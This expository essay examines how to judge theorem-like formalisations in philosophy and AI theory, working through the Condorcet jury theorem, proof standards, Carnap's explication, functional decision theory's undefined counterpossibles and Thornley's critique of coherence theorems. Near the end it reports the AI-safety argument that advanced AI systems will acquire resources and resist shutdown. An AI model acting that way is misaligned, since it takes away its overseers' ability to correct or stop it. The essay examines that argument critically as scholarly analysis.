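# Exploratory formalisations in philosophy and AI theory: how to judge theorem-like claims that lack validation

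## What a theorem proves and what an exploratory formalisation does

Philosophers and AI theorists often try to sharpen an informal question by putting it into symbols. They define words such as "rational", "evidence" or "agent" exactly, state some assumptions, derive a consequence and present it as mathematics, sometimes under the heading "Theorem". Some of these results deserve that heading, but others are exploratory formalisations, which are sets of definitions and formulas that an author uses to think through an informal question and offers before anyone has checked the definitions, the proofs or the fit to the question. "Exploratory formalisation" is a descriptive phrase rather than an established technical term, and it isn't a criticism. Many good theories presumably started this way, but problems arise when readers mistake exploratory work for a finished theory.

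A theorem is a precise statement that someone has proved from stated assumptions. The proof shows that if the assumptions hold, the conclusion holds too. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014), in *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, call this a conditional guarantee and add that no other kind of evidence can offer one.

A conjecture is just as precise as a theorem but has no proof. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (8 = 3 + 5). When Weber and colleagues wrote, computers had confirmed it for even numbers up to about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Every tested even number above 100,000 had more than 500 pairs of primes adding up to it, so none of these came close to being a counterexample. Most mathematicians regard the conjecture as true, but without a proof it is not a theorem.

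A proof sketch lies between the two: it outlines a proof but leaves steps for someone to fill in. A model, by contrast, is a simplified structure that people study in the hope of learning about the thing it stands for. How this can work is a long-running question in the philosophy of science. An exploratory formalisation may contain a model, a conjecture and a couple of proof sketches, and its author may not yet know which parts are which.

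Mathematicians, too, publish before the proofs exist. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, quote the algebraic geometer Yuri Manin in defence of this practice. Manin's examples are André Weil's conjectures and the Langlands programme, two bodies of informed guesses that shaped later research. But Manin also thought that the worst difficulty in checking a proof usually lies in missing or insufficient definitions, because errors are easy to detect once everything is strictly defined. Formalisations of philosophical questions tend to be weakest in their definitions. Specialists could say what would make Weil's conjectures false, but a reader who meets a new formal definition of "agency" often can't say what would falsify the claims built on it.

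### From an informal question to a claim about the world

The route has six steps. It starts from a target, which is the informal concept, question or part of the world that the author wants to understand. Definitions replace vague words with exact ones, and assumptions state what the author takes to be true of the things defined. The derivation is the chain of reasoning from the definitions and assumptions to a formal conclusion. Interpretation turns that conclusion into a claim about the target. Finally, a test compares the claim with something outside the formalism, such as data or cases where the answer is known independently.

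A proof covers the derivation and nothing else on the list. So when someone describes a formal result as "validated", the word could mean any of these:

- the derivation is correct;
- the definitions and assumptions are adequate to the target;
- the result, once interpreted, fits the target.

A claim can pass one of these checks and fail another. Weber and colleagues point out that even in mathematics, a theorem can be false although its proof is logically correct, for example because the definitions fail to capture the intended concepts. An argument can also reach a true conclusion without being a proof. Weber's *Proof as a cluster concept in mathematical practice* reproduces a student's argument that the square of every odd number is odd, which rests only on the examples 1, 9 and 25 and the student's confidence that the pattern will continue.

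### The Condorcet jury theorem, step by step

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first jury theorem. He asked whether a group judges better than one person does, and whether a larger group judges better than a small one. A trial jury is the standard illustration because, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem* explains, all the jurors want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and they differ only in their opinion of the accused. Condorcet's questions make sense only if a correct answer exists apart from the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats this assumption as the central philosophical commitment of the literature.

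There are *n* voters (an odd number, to avoid ties) and two options, one of them correct. The group decides by majority, and the quality of its decision is defined as the probability that the majority picks the correct option. These definitions leave out much of what we ordinarily mean by a good decision, including fairness and cost. They also treat convicting an innocent person as neither better nor worse than acquitting a guilty one.

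Condorcet's jury theorem has two assumptions. Every voter has the same probability *p* > 1/2 of being right (competence), and whether one voter is right has no statistical bearing on whether another is (independence).

With three voters and *p* = 0.6, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability 0.6³ = 0.216, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The total is 0.648, somewhat better than a single voter's 0.6. For 101 such voters, it is about 0.98.

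To see why size helps in general, start with 2*m* + 1 voters and add two more. The newcomers can change the outcome only where a single vote decided it. If the correct side was one vote short, it wins when both newcomers are right; if it was one vote ahead, it loses when both are wrong. Subtracting the loss from the gain, the change in the probability of a correct majority is

$$\binom{2m+1}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^{m+1}\,(2p-1).$$

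This is positive whenever *p* is between one half and 1. (With *m* = 0 and *p* = 0.6, it is 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, the increase from 0.6 to 0.648.) As the group grows without limit, the share of correct votes approaches *p* by the law of large numbers. Since *p* is above one half, the probability of a correct majority tends to 1.

That is a theorem, and it is usually interpreted to mean that crowds are wise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy splits this claim into two hypotheses, that larger groups are more reliable and that huge groups are practically infallible.

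If all three voters instead copy one leader who is right with probability 0.6, each voter is still right with probability 0.6. But the majority is right exactly when the leader is, so its probability of being right stays at 0.6 however many voters there are. If the voters are independent but each is right with probability 0.4, the factor 2*p* − 1 is negative, and each added pair of voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With three voters, the majority is right with probability 0.352. The mathematics is still sound in both cases, but Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply to either, because the voters in the first aren't independent and those in the second are each right less than half the time.

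Outright copying is easy to spot, and a secret ballot prevents some of it, but secrecy does not guarantee independence. Jurors hear the same witnesses and share a language and a culture, and these common causes make their errors coincide even if they never speak to one another. Suppose, as a made-up case, that the evidence is sound three times in four and misleading otherwise. Each juror is right with probability 0.7 when the evidence is sound and 0.3 when it misleads, and the jurors judge independently given the state of the evidence. Each is then right with probability 0.6 overall, as before. A majority of three is right with probability 0.642, almost as high as for independent voters. But a majority of 101 reaches only 0.75, and adding more jurors cannot raise it above that, because a huge jury with misleading evidence is almost certain to be wrong.

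| Situation | One voter | Three voters | 101 voters | Which of Condorcet's assumptions fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, *p* = 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.98 | neither |
| All copy one leader | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | independence |
| Evidence misleads one time in four | 0.6 | 0.642 | 0.75 | independence |
| Independent, *p* = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.02 | competence |

One version of the theorem requires independence only once the common causes are held fixed, and it reaches the same optimistic conclusion. But it also requires every voter to be better than a coin toss whatever the common causes turn out to be, and in the made-up case that fails whenever the evidence misleads. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, describe this as a fundamental tension between the two premises. The more circumstances one holds fixed to make independence believable, the more likely it is that some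 of them leave voters worse than chance.

Nobody has good reason to think that enormous electorates are infallible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that theorems with this conclusion might count as arguments against their own assumptions. Later theorists weakened the competence assumption accordingly. In one version, voters need only be competent by any given margin more often than they are incompetent by that margin, a condition the jurors in the made-up case satisfy. Larger juries are then still more reliable, but infallibility no longer follows. When a proved result has an incredible reading, it seems right to keep the proof and re-examine the assumptions.

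A direct test would need a record of how each person voted in many decisions whose correct answers later came to light. One could then estimate both *p* and how much people's errors tend to coincide. Doctors who read scans before a biopsy settles the diagnosis could supply such data. Criminal juries mostly can't, because there is seldom a better way to establish whether the defendant was guilty than the trial itself.

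### What mathematicians accept as a proof

Condorcet's derivation is short and standard. People can disagree about whether a longer or less standard argument is a proof.

Logicians define a formal proof as a sequence of sentences that begins from axioms and moves by explicit rules to the theorem. Few proofs in mathematical journals look like this. On what philosophers call the Standard View, a journal proof is correct if somebody could, with enough work, turn it into a formal proof, which programs called proof assistants can check. Weatherall and Wolfson grant that this conversion is generally possible for arguments that mathematicians accept, but they deny that it explains why proofs are valuable. On their account, the value has more to do with the understanding that proofs give. According to *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), errors large and small are common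 in the literature, though mathematicians with good intuition tend to write proofs that are largely correct and mostly fixable.

Weber suggests that we stop looking for a single essence of proof. He describes a typical proof as convincing, comprehensible to a human mathematician, deductive, clear enough for a reader to fill its gaps, written in an accepted notation with accepted moves, and approved by other mathematicians. He expects people to agree that an argument with all these features is a proof, and to disagree about arguments with only some of them.

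The evidence fits this fairly well. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments qualified as a proof. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report the figures in *What do mathematicians mean by proof?*. More than 98% agreed on three of the arguments, accepting two textbook proofs and rejecting an argument from examples alone. Only two arguments were disputed: 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% accepted a purely visual one. Most of those who judged the disputed arguments knew that colleagues might disagree.

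Mathematicians can disagree about ordinary arguments as well. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) describes a study in which 109 research mathematicians read a purported proof that the integral of 1/*x* is the logarithm of *x* plus a constant. The argument swapped a limit and an integral without justifying the step, which is valid in this case but not in general. Only 27% judged the argument valid, including half of the applied mathematicians and 17% of the pure mathematicians.

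Carelessness explains little of the split. When the researchers then pointed out the missing justification, more than 80% of both groups found the criticism reasonable. "Both groups" could mean those who had accepted the argument and those who hadn't, or the applied and the pure mathematicians.

Yet 24 of the 29 who had accepted the argument still thought the gap was small enough to leave and did not make the argument invalid. A single argument can't show how often mathematicians disagree in general, but this one shows that they sometimes disagree about how serious a gap is even when they have all seen it.

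Mathematicians agree much more on how to describe proof. Davies and colleagues collected 175 short explanations of the word from students and mathematicians, and had 29 mathematicians compare them in pairs. When the researchers split these judges at random into two groups, the groups' rankings correlated at 0.68, compared with 0.39 for judges without mathematical training. The favourite explanation described a coherent argument that establishes an assertion from an agreed starting point. People on either side of the calculus dispute could accept that description, so a shared definition does little to settle disagreements about a particular gap in a proof.

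Recent work on AI-written mathematics has had to allow for disagreement among experts. *RMA* (2026), a paper on AI agents for research mathematics, counts a solution in the first of its two problem sets as correct only if all the assigned experts accept it, and as incorrect only if they all reject it. It classes all other solutions in that set as inconclusive.

Weber also asked mathematicians what they would expect if a respected colleague told them that Smith had proved an old conjecture in their field. On average, they gave a 92% chance that reading the proof would leave them highly confident of the result and an 81% chance that it would make them certain. They gave a 78% chance that they could fill any gap themselves and a 73% chance that the proof would be published in a respected outlet. An author who writes "Theorem" above an unchecked derivation invites similar expectations. These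 expectations concern a mathematical statement and its proof, so even if the derivation later meets them, a reader still has to ask whether the definitions and assumptions suit the target.

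## Turning an ordinary idea into a definition

A formal definition suits its target if the exact concept can serve the purposes for which people wanted the ordinary one. In the middle of the twentieth century, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap turned this idea into a method called explication, which replaces a vague concept with an exact one that serves a stated purpose. For example, people once used "fish" for almost anything that lives in water, including whales, and zoologists replaced that concept with a narrower one that excludes whales. Whales still counted as fish in the old sense, but zoologists preferred the narrower concept because much more is true of all the animals it covers.

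Carnap had four criteria for a good replacement:

- similarity: people can use the new concept in place of the old one for the intended purposes;
- exactness: clear rules govern its use;
- fruitfulness: it allows people to state many general laws or theorems;
- simplicity: it is as simple as the other criteria allow.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap did not offer his list of criteria for a good explication as complete, or as a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. Exactness does not require symbols either. Brun (2016) warns against assuming that the method requires them just because Carnap's own explications were formal.

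Making something exact involves choices, even in mathematics. In *Proof and Prejudice*, Tanswell (2012) took a simple informal proof about a chessboard with missing squares and rewrote it for a proof-checking program. He then went through the decisions he had made and compared the process to explication.

Those choices lead to the main objection to explication, that making a concept exact can change the subject. Someone who asks whether an act was rational, and receives a theorem about maximising expected utility, may have the answer to a different question. Carnap's method partly answers this objection by requiring the author to clarify, before defining anything, which uses of the old concept the new one should preserve. The new concept then has to be similar to the old one in those uses. One can also reply that changing the subject is sometimes an improvement, as when zoologists redefined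 "fish" to exclude whales. But they could do so because nothing they wanted to know depended on counting whales as fish. A philosopher who defines "rational" so that a disputed choice counts as rational can't then cite the definition as evidence about that choice.

Clarification sometimes reveals that one word covers two concepts. Carnap's own case was "probability", which can mean how often something happens in the long run or how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis. Two people who define these exactly may seem to disagree when they are talking about different things. Carnap concentrated on evidential support, and his measures of it depend on the formal language in which one states the hypothesis and the evidence. In ordinary life we don't expect the strength of the evidence to depend on that. (Critics have a similar complaint about "natural abstractions", a proposed account of the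 concepts that different minds would share, whose definitions depend on the choice of variables.)

### Two definitions of "what would happen if"

Carnap's criteria can also favour different definitions of the same phrase. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose, need an exact version of "what would happen if I did this?". Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the expected utility of an action *a* as

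$$\mathcal{EU}(a) = \sum_{j} P(a \hookrightarrow o_j;\, x)\cdot \mathcal{U}(o_j).$$

Here $\mathcal{U}(o_j)$ is the value of the outcome $o_j$, and *P* is the probability that this outcome would follow if the agent did *a* after observing *x*. The hooked arrow stands for "if" and still needs a definition.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) defines it by ordinary conditional probability, which is how likely the outcome is given the news that the agent does *a*. Causal decision theory (CDT) defines it by intervention, in which one imagines setting the action to *a*, updates whatever the action causes, and leaves everything else alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation for this, in which do(*a*) means "set the action to *a*".

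Suppose an agent can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, we might infer that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would have been poorer. Intervention matches the ordinary meaning here better than conditional probability does.

The difference matters more in the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. People with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time, and others 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. For illustration, suppose that half of all people smoke, and that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion. Conditional probability then gives smoking an expected value of $207,000 and refraining $794,000,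 because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. Under intervention, the risk of cancer is 50% either way, so smoking has an expected value of $501,000 and refraining $500,000.

Conditional probability and intervention both give exact definitions. Conditional probability is simpler because it needs only the agent's probabilities, while intervention also needs a graph of what causes what. But intervention seems closer to what we ordinarily mean.

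Similarity to the ordinary idea is less help in Newcomb's problem, where people disagree about the ordinary answer. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor who is right 99% of the time predicted that the agent would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). EDT uses conditional probability, which makes one-boxing worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Under CDT, which treats the choice as an intervention, the choice can't affect what is already in the box, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more however likely the box is to be full. EDT agents usually end up with more money, but defenders of CDT answer that the problem rewards irrationality.

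### Wishful mnemonics

A definition can also seem to fit its target because of the name its author gave it. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained about AI researchers who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. A computer runs the same instructions whatever their name, so calling a program's main loop UNDERSTAND gives no reason to think that it understands anything. He wrote that a researcher who does this is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and misleads himself most of all. He advised researchers to call the loop G0034 instead and see whether anyone still believes that it carries out some part of understanding. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts that Melanie Mitchell later used the phrase for one of the fallacies she found in thinking about AI.

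McDermott applied the same test to stored knowledge. A program might record that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node named HAPPINESS to a node named STATE-OF-MIND with a link named IS-A. If the second node is renamed G1073, the program records that happiness is a G1073, which he thought looked much more dubious. Yudkowsky retells the example in his essay *Truly Part of You* and suggests replacing every suggestive name with a random symbol. The record becomes something like R7(G0512, G1073), which could equally mean "a spaniel is a dog".

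Meaningless names can be harmless. Mathematicians call certain structures "rings" and "fields" without drawing conclusions from the everyday meanings of those words. Some names also pass the test of being replaced with an arbitrary label. If someone replaced "temperature" with "G17" throughout a physics textbook, a patient reader could work out what G17 was from its connections with thermometers, melting ice and gas pressure.

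One can apply the test to a philosophical result by replacing "rational agent" with "type-K function" throughout and seeing which conclusions still seem to follow. A definition of "power" in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, is another good candidate. A definition that fails the test can still be useful, but its author has yet to give a reason for connecting the formal object with the ordinary word.

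### The formula of functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) has a different fault, in that one part of its formula is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed FDT to recommend both one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem. Under FDT, an agent considers which output of its decision procedure would be best, rather than which physical act would be best.

Their analogy is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other, because both compute the same sum. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent resembles the second calculator. So an agent who imagines its procedure giving a different output should imagine a different prediction as well. The lesion doesn't compute anything of the kind, and the agent can imagine a different choice without imagining a different lesion. Yudkowsky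 and Soares call the predictor's kind of dependence "subjunctive dependence". Their formula is

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x) := \underset{a\in\mathcal{A}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x}) = a)\big).$$

The symbols mean the following:

- *x* is what the agent has observed, and *P* is its probability distribution over the variables in its model of the world.
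- *G* is a graph whose arrows show which variables would change if another did. Some arrows are causal, and others run from mathematical facts to whatever depends on them.
- FDT(<u>*P*</u>, <u>*G*</u>, <u>*x*</u>), with underlining, is a variable inside the agent's model. It represents the output of the agent's own procedure for those inputs. Without underlining, FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is the action that the procedure actually produces.
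- do(… = *a*) sets that variable to *a* and updates everything that depends on it according to *G*.
- *V* is the utility of the outcome, and 𝔼 is its average under the updated probabilities.
- argmax picks the action *a*, from the set 𝒜 of available actions, for which this average is highest.

The procedure refers to itself, but this is harmless because a program can contain a description of itself without having already computed its output.

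In the paper's graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the procedure's output to both the agent's act and the prediction. Setting the output to "one box" makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full, and setting it to "both boxes" makes it 1% likely. The expected values are $990,000 and $11,000, so the agent one-boxes. If we delete the arrow to the prediction, the chance of a full box is the same either way, and two-boxing has the higher expected value by $1,000. The recommendation therefore depends on whether the graph includes that arrow, and the formula has no rule for deciding this.

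We can often test causal arrows by experiment, changing one thing and watching another. But a function can't give a different output for the same input. If the procedure outputs "one box", then "it outputs both boxes" is false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 7337". To compare the options, the agent has to work out what else would be true if this mathematical falsehood were true. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible. The formula requires a counterpossible for every available action except the one the procedure outputs.

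McDermott's renaming test shows the gap between an ordinary idea and its formal definition. When the agent has observed nothing, CDT and FDT both choose the *a* that maximises 𝔼(*V* | do(*Z* = *a*)). The two theories differ only in what *Z* means and which arrows lead from it.

| Theory | What the agent imagines changing | What it needs besides probabilities | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
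|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | its evidence about what it does | nothing | one-box | refrain |
| CDT | its physical act | a causal graph | two-box | smoke |
| FDT | the output of its procedure | a graph that also covers logical dependence | one-box | smoke |

Yudkowsky and Soares first write their formula with an operator called "true", which would update the agent's probabilities as if a given logical sentence were true, but they concede that it isn't clear how to define it. Supplying the graph as an input avoids the need for this operator, though someone still has to construct the graph. They describe their formula as resting on "shakier philosophical foundations" than CDT's, and they don't know whether anyone can construct such a graph satisfactorily within Pearl's framework. They write that working out how to do so is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

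They nonetheless call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false. This example supports their view less than it seems to, because nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, and being unsure about a statement is different from supposing the opposite of something one has already worked out.

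### The dispute over the undefined part

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal, which rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he objects that we have no good models for supposing impossible propositions, and he gives three reasons to doubt that such models would be easy to develop.

Mathematicians reason from a false supposition when they prove something by contradiction, and they accept whatever follows from it. Everything follows from a contradiction, so on that approach, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

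Supposing a false output may also make an agent's probabilities incoherent. The agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which may entail that the output is false. The agent would then be certain of some statements without being certain of what they entail, which the rules of probability forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares claim support from a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, but according to Schwarz, the theorem assumes that probabilities remain coherent under supposition.

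Schwarz also asks whether, when we suppose that FDT gives a different output in one problem, we may keep its outputs in other problems fixed. If not, the agent might choose an act in this problem because of the advantages of a different act in another. He suggests supposing something possible instead: "I am the kind of agent who chooses *a* in this problem". He doesn't see why FDT wasn't defined this way.

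Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT has a parallel difficulty, since a deterministic agent can take only one action and CDT requires it to imagine taking others. Schwarz denies the parallel. He says that when we imagine someone taking one box, we also imagine that their decision function outputs one-boxing, and that nothing in this scenario is impossible.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, concludes that without an account of these suppositions FDT is less a theory than "a promissory note". He imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. This predictor does not run anything like the agent's decision procedure, so FDT would seem to treat the prediction as merely correlated with the agent's choice and recommend two-boxing. But the case for one-boxing did not seem to depend on how the predictor worked.

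MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two things run the same algorithm. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two calculators compute the same function in different notation if the foreign minus sign means "positive", but different functions if it means "negative". He thinks the answer depends only on how we interpret the sign. If he is right, even a complete theory of counterpossibles would leave some arrows undetermined.

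Critics also attack FDT's advice. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* lists this as a separate problem from the missing account. In a case that MacAskill calls Bomb, the agent can take the left-hand box for free or pay $100 to take the right-hand box, which is empty. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times has left a note explaining that she put a bomb in the left-hand box because she predicted the agent would take the right-hand one. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the left-hand box, even though the agent will then die painfully.

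Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, defended the theory in a comment on MacAskill's post. He wrote that FDT was an umbrella term, partly vague by design, and that updateless decision theory (UDT) is more concrete. UDT picks the policy with the highest expected utility, calculated from the probabilities the agent had before observing anything. From that standpoint, always taking the left-hand box saves $100 and carries a 10<sup>−24</sup> chance of death, which is worth it unless dying is worse than losing 10<sup>26</sup> dollars. MacAskill objects that an agent who has seen the bomb shouldn't still be weighing that chance. Demski's reply gives a clear standard for problems with a single decision-maker, but he grants that it doesn't cover uncertainty about logical facts, which is the subject of the missing account.

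The June 2026 blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argued both that FDT is too underspecified to give real recommendations and that the recommendations it supposedly gives are extremely implausible. Taken literally, these complaints conflict, but they are consistent if the implausible recommendations come from graphs that the theory's supporters have drawn by intuition.

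### Attempts to fill the gap

The search for an account began before FDT was named. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discussed one approach based on graphs and another in which the agent searches for proofs about what follows from each of its actions.

Proof search can produce what Jessica Taylor calls "spurious counterfactuals" in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*. In classical logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose an agent choosing between $5 and $10 becomes certain, before it acts, that it will take the $5. It can then validly prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing", because it won't take the $10. This conditional is useless as a guide to action, but it makes the $5 look better, so the agent takes the $5 and confirms its original certainty.

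Later authors have mostly changed the theory. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post from July 2026, grants that FDT has problems with its definitions and sketches a "pragmatic" variant meant to avoid MacAskill's and Schwarz's objections. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) defines EDT and CDT with structural equations, a standard tool for representing causes. He then proposes a rival to FDT, rather than a completed version of it, in which agents maximise a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility. Yudkowsky and Soares said they lacked a general measure for comparing decision theories. Sjölander supplies one, based on how a population would fare if everyone had to follow a given theory, and his theory is optimal by that measure under certain assumptions.

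*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, also from July 2026, describes the debate as an impasse and suggests that the two sides have different aims. MacAskill had already suspected this, because CDT and EDT assess acts, while much of the case for FDT concerns which procedure is best for an agent to have. In Carnap's terms, the two sides may have skipped the clarification step and defined different concepts under one name. That might explain why they find each other's verdicts so strange, but it wouldn't settle how to draw the arrows.

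Even with this gap, the formula is useful for organising cases. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares the theories by how much their hypothetical worlds differ from the real one: EDT's differ the most, CDT's the least, and FDT's fall in between. Given a graph, anyone can calculate what FDT recommends, and people who get different answers can look for the arrow they disagree about. The cases also set requirements for a rule that would complete the theory. It should connect the agent's procedure to a predictor who has an accurate model of it, but not to the lesion. It also has to settle how to treat the predictor who knows only that the agent is Scottish.

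## Checking whether the assumptions are stated and plausible

An argument can fail because a term is undefined, as when functional decision theory gives no rule for drawing the graph that its formula needs. It can also fail with every term defined, if the conclusion depends on an assumption that the author never stated or that doesn't hold in the case being studied. Statements of the jury theorem include its independence assumption, so a reader can immediately ask whether real voters are independent, but with other results the reader has to find the assumptions first.

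A check of the assumptions has four steps:

- list them, including any that are built into the definitions and the notation;
- work out which ones the conclusion needs;
- drop each in turn and see what still follows;
- ask whether the target satisfies those the conclusion needs.

Assumptions can be hard to list because some are built into the notation. An author who uses a real number *u*(*x*) for the value of an outcome has assumed that any two outcomes are comparable, because one of two real numbers is always at least as large as the other. The author may never state this assumption, yet it turned out to be the most important one in a long dispute about how advanced AI systems will behave.

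### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit the idea of maximising expected utility. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. An agent strictly prefers X to Y if it likes X at least as much as Y but doesn't like Y at least as much as X. There are four axioms:

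- Completeness: for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X, or both.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it strictly prefers X to Y, it also strictly prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, when it gets Z otherwise in both cases.
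- Continuity: if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it strictly prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and strictly prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if one can assign numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. Such an agent counts as an expected utility maximiser, whether or not it calculates anything.

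Dropping the continuity axiom shows how much a result can depend on one assumption. Suppose someone prefers $2 to $1 and $1 to death, and won't accept any risk of death, however small, to get the extra dollar. These preferences can satisfy the other three axioms, but no number for death fits them, because whatever the number, a small enough risk would be worth taking.

### The claim about coherence theorems

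Writers on AI safety have used theorems like this one to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. *Coherence theorems*, on the online reference work Arbital, repeats an example of intransitive preferences from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and so wastes a lot of money on taxis. This person follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would have been better in some way they care about and worse in none.

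The general argument has two premises. One is that, according to certain "coherence theorems", any agent that isn't an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies. The other is that sufficiently advanced AI systems won't follow dominated strategies. It follows that such systems will be expected utility maximisers. Many writers add that they will therefore tend to acquire resources and resist shutdown.

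In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no such theorems exist. He compared the results that people had cited with the premise.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What the coherence argument still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent is an expected utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy the four axioms | A link to dominated strategies |
| Savage | A similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | A link to dominated strategies |
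| Bolker–Jeffrey | Another result of the same type | A link to dominated strategies |
| Dutch book | An agent is open to bets that guarantee a loss if and only if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions are probabilities on a different scale | Any constraint on preferences, and a link to dominated strategies |
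| Complete class | A policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out | A reason to expect complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

The complete class theorem comes closest, because its conclusion does concern dominated strategies. But someone who relies on it has to defend completeness separately.

Completeness is not a trivial assumption, because it forbids what Thornley calls a preferential gap, where an agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. An agent with two options has to do something, but its choice may not reveal a preference, and its wavering may reveal a gap rather than indifference. Suppose an agent has no preference between two pots of ten dollar bills. If we add a dollar to either pot, the agent will want that pot, so it was indifferent. Now suppose it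 has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may not make the agent prefer the egg. In that case it has a preferential gap, since an indifferent agent would have taken the egg and the dollar.

The usual argument against gaps is that they can leave the agent worse off. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between either of them and B. Suppose it starts with A and someone offers to swap A for B. The agent may agree, since it doesn't prefer A to B. If the same person then offers to swap B for A-minus, it may agree again. It would then have the egg without the dollar, although it could have kept both. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump.

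But the agent's preferences don't require it to accept both trades. Thornley suggests that it never choose an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Having turned down A, the agent refuses A-minus and keeps the album, which it doesn't regard as worse than A.

Could the rule ever make the agent act against its preferences? Thornley argues that it can't, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and that it can foresee the trades and its own later choices. Suppose it turned down X in order to choose between Y and Z, and the rule now forbids Y because Y is worse than X. This would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then Z would be worse than X too, by transitivity, and an agent who foresaw this would have kept X. (An agent that can't foresee the trades may still lose, but then one can blame its ignorance rather than its preferences.)

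Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives money-pump arguments for all four axioms. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so they give no support if completeness is the axiom in doubt. His arguments also concern what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is a prediction about machines. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid this kind of loss by following Thornley's rule. This doesn't establish whether future AI systems will have incomplete preferences or, if they do, whether they will follow such a rule.

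### Replies to Thornley

One commenter replied with a short coherence theorem of their own. Suppose a function gives the amount an agent would pay to switch from any possible world to any other, and no round trip leaves the agent poorer. If the agent would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, it must demand payment to go from 3 back to 1. Otherwise it could return to world 1 with less money, as in the taxi example.

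Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences, which an agent can avoid without being an expected utility maximiser. The commenter had already noted that the theorem implicitly assumes completeness, because a function that sets a price for every switch rules out gaps in the agent's preferences. A reader who checked only the sentences that begin with "suppose" would miss this sort of assumption.

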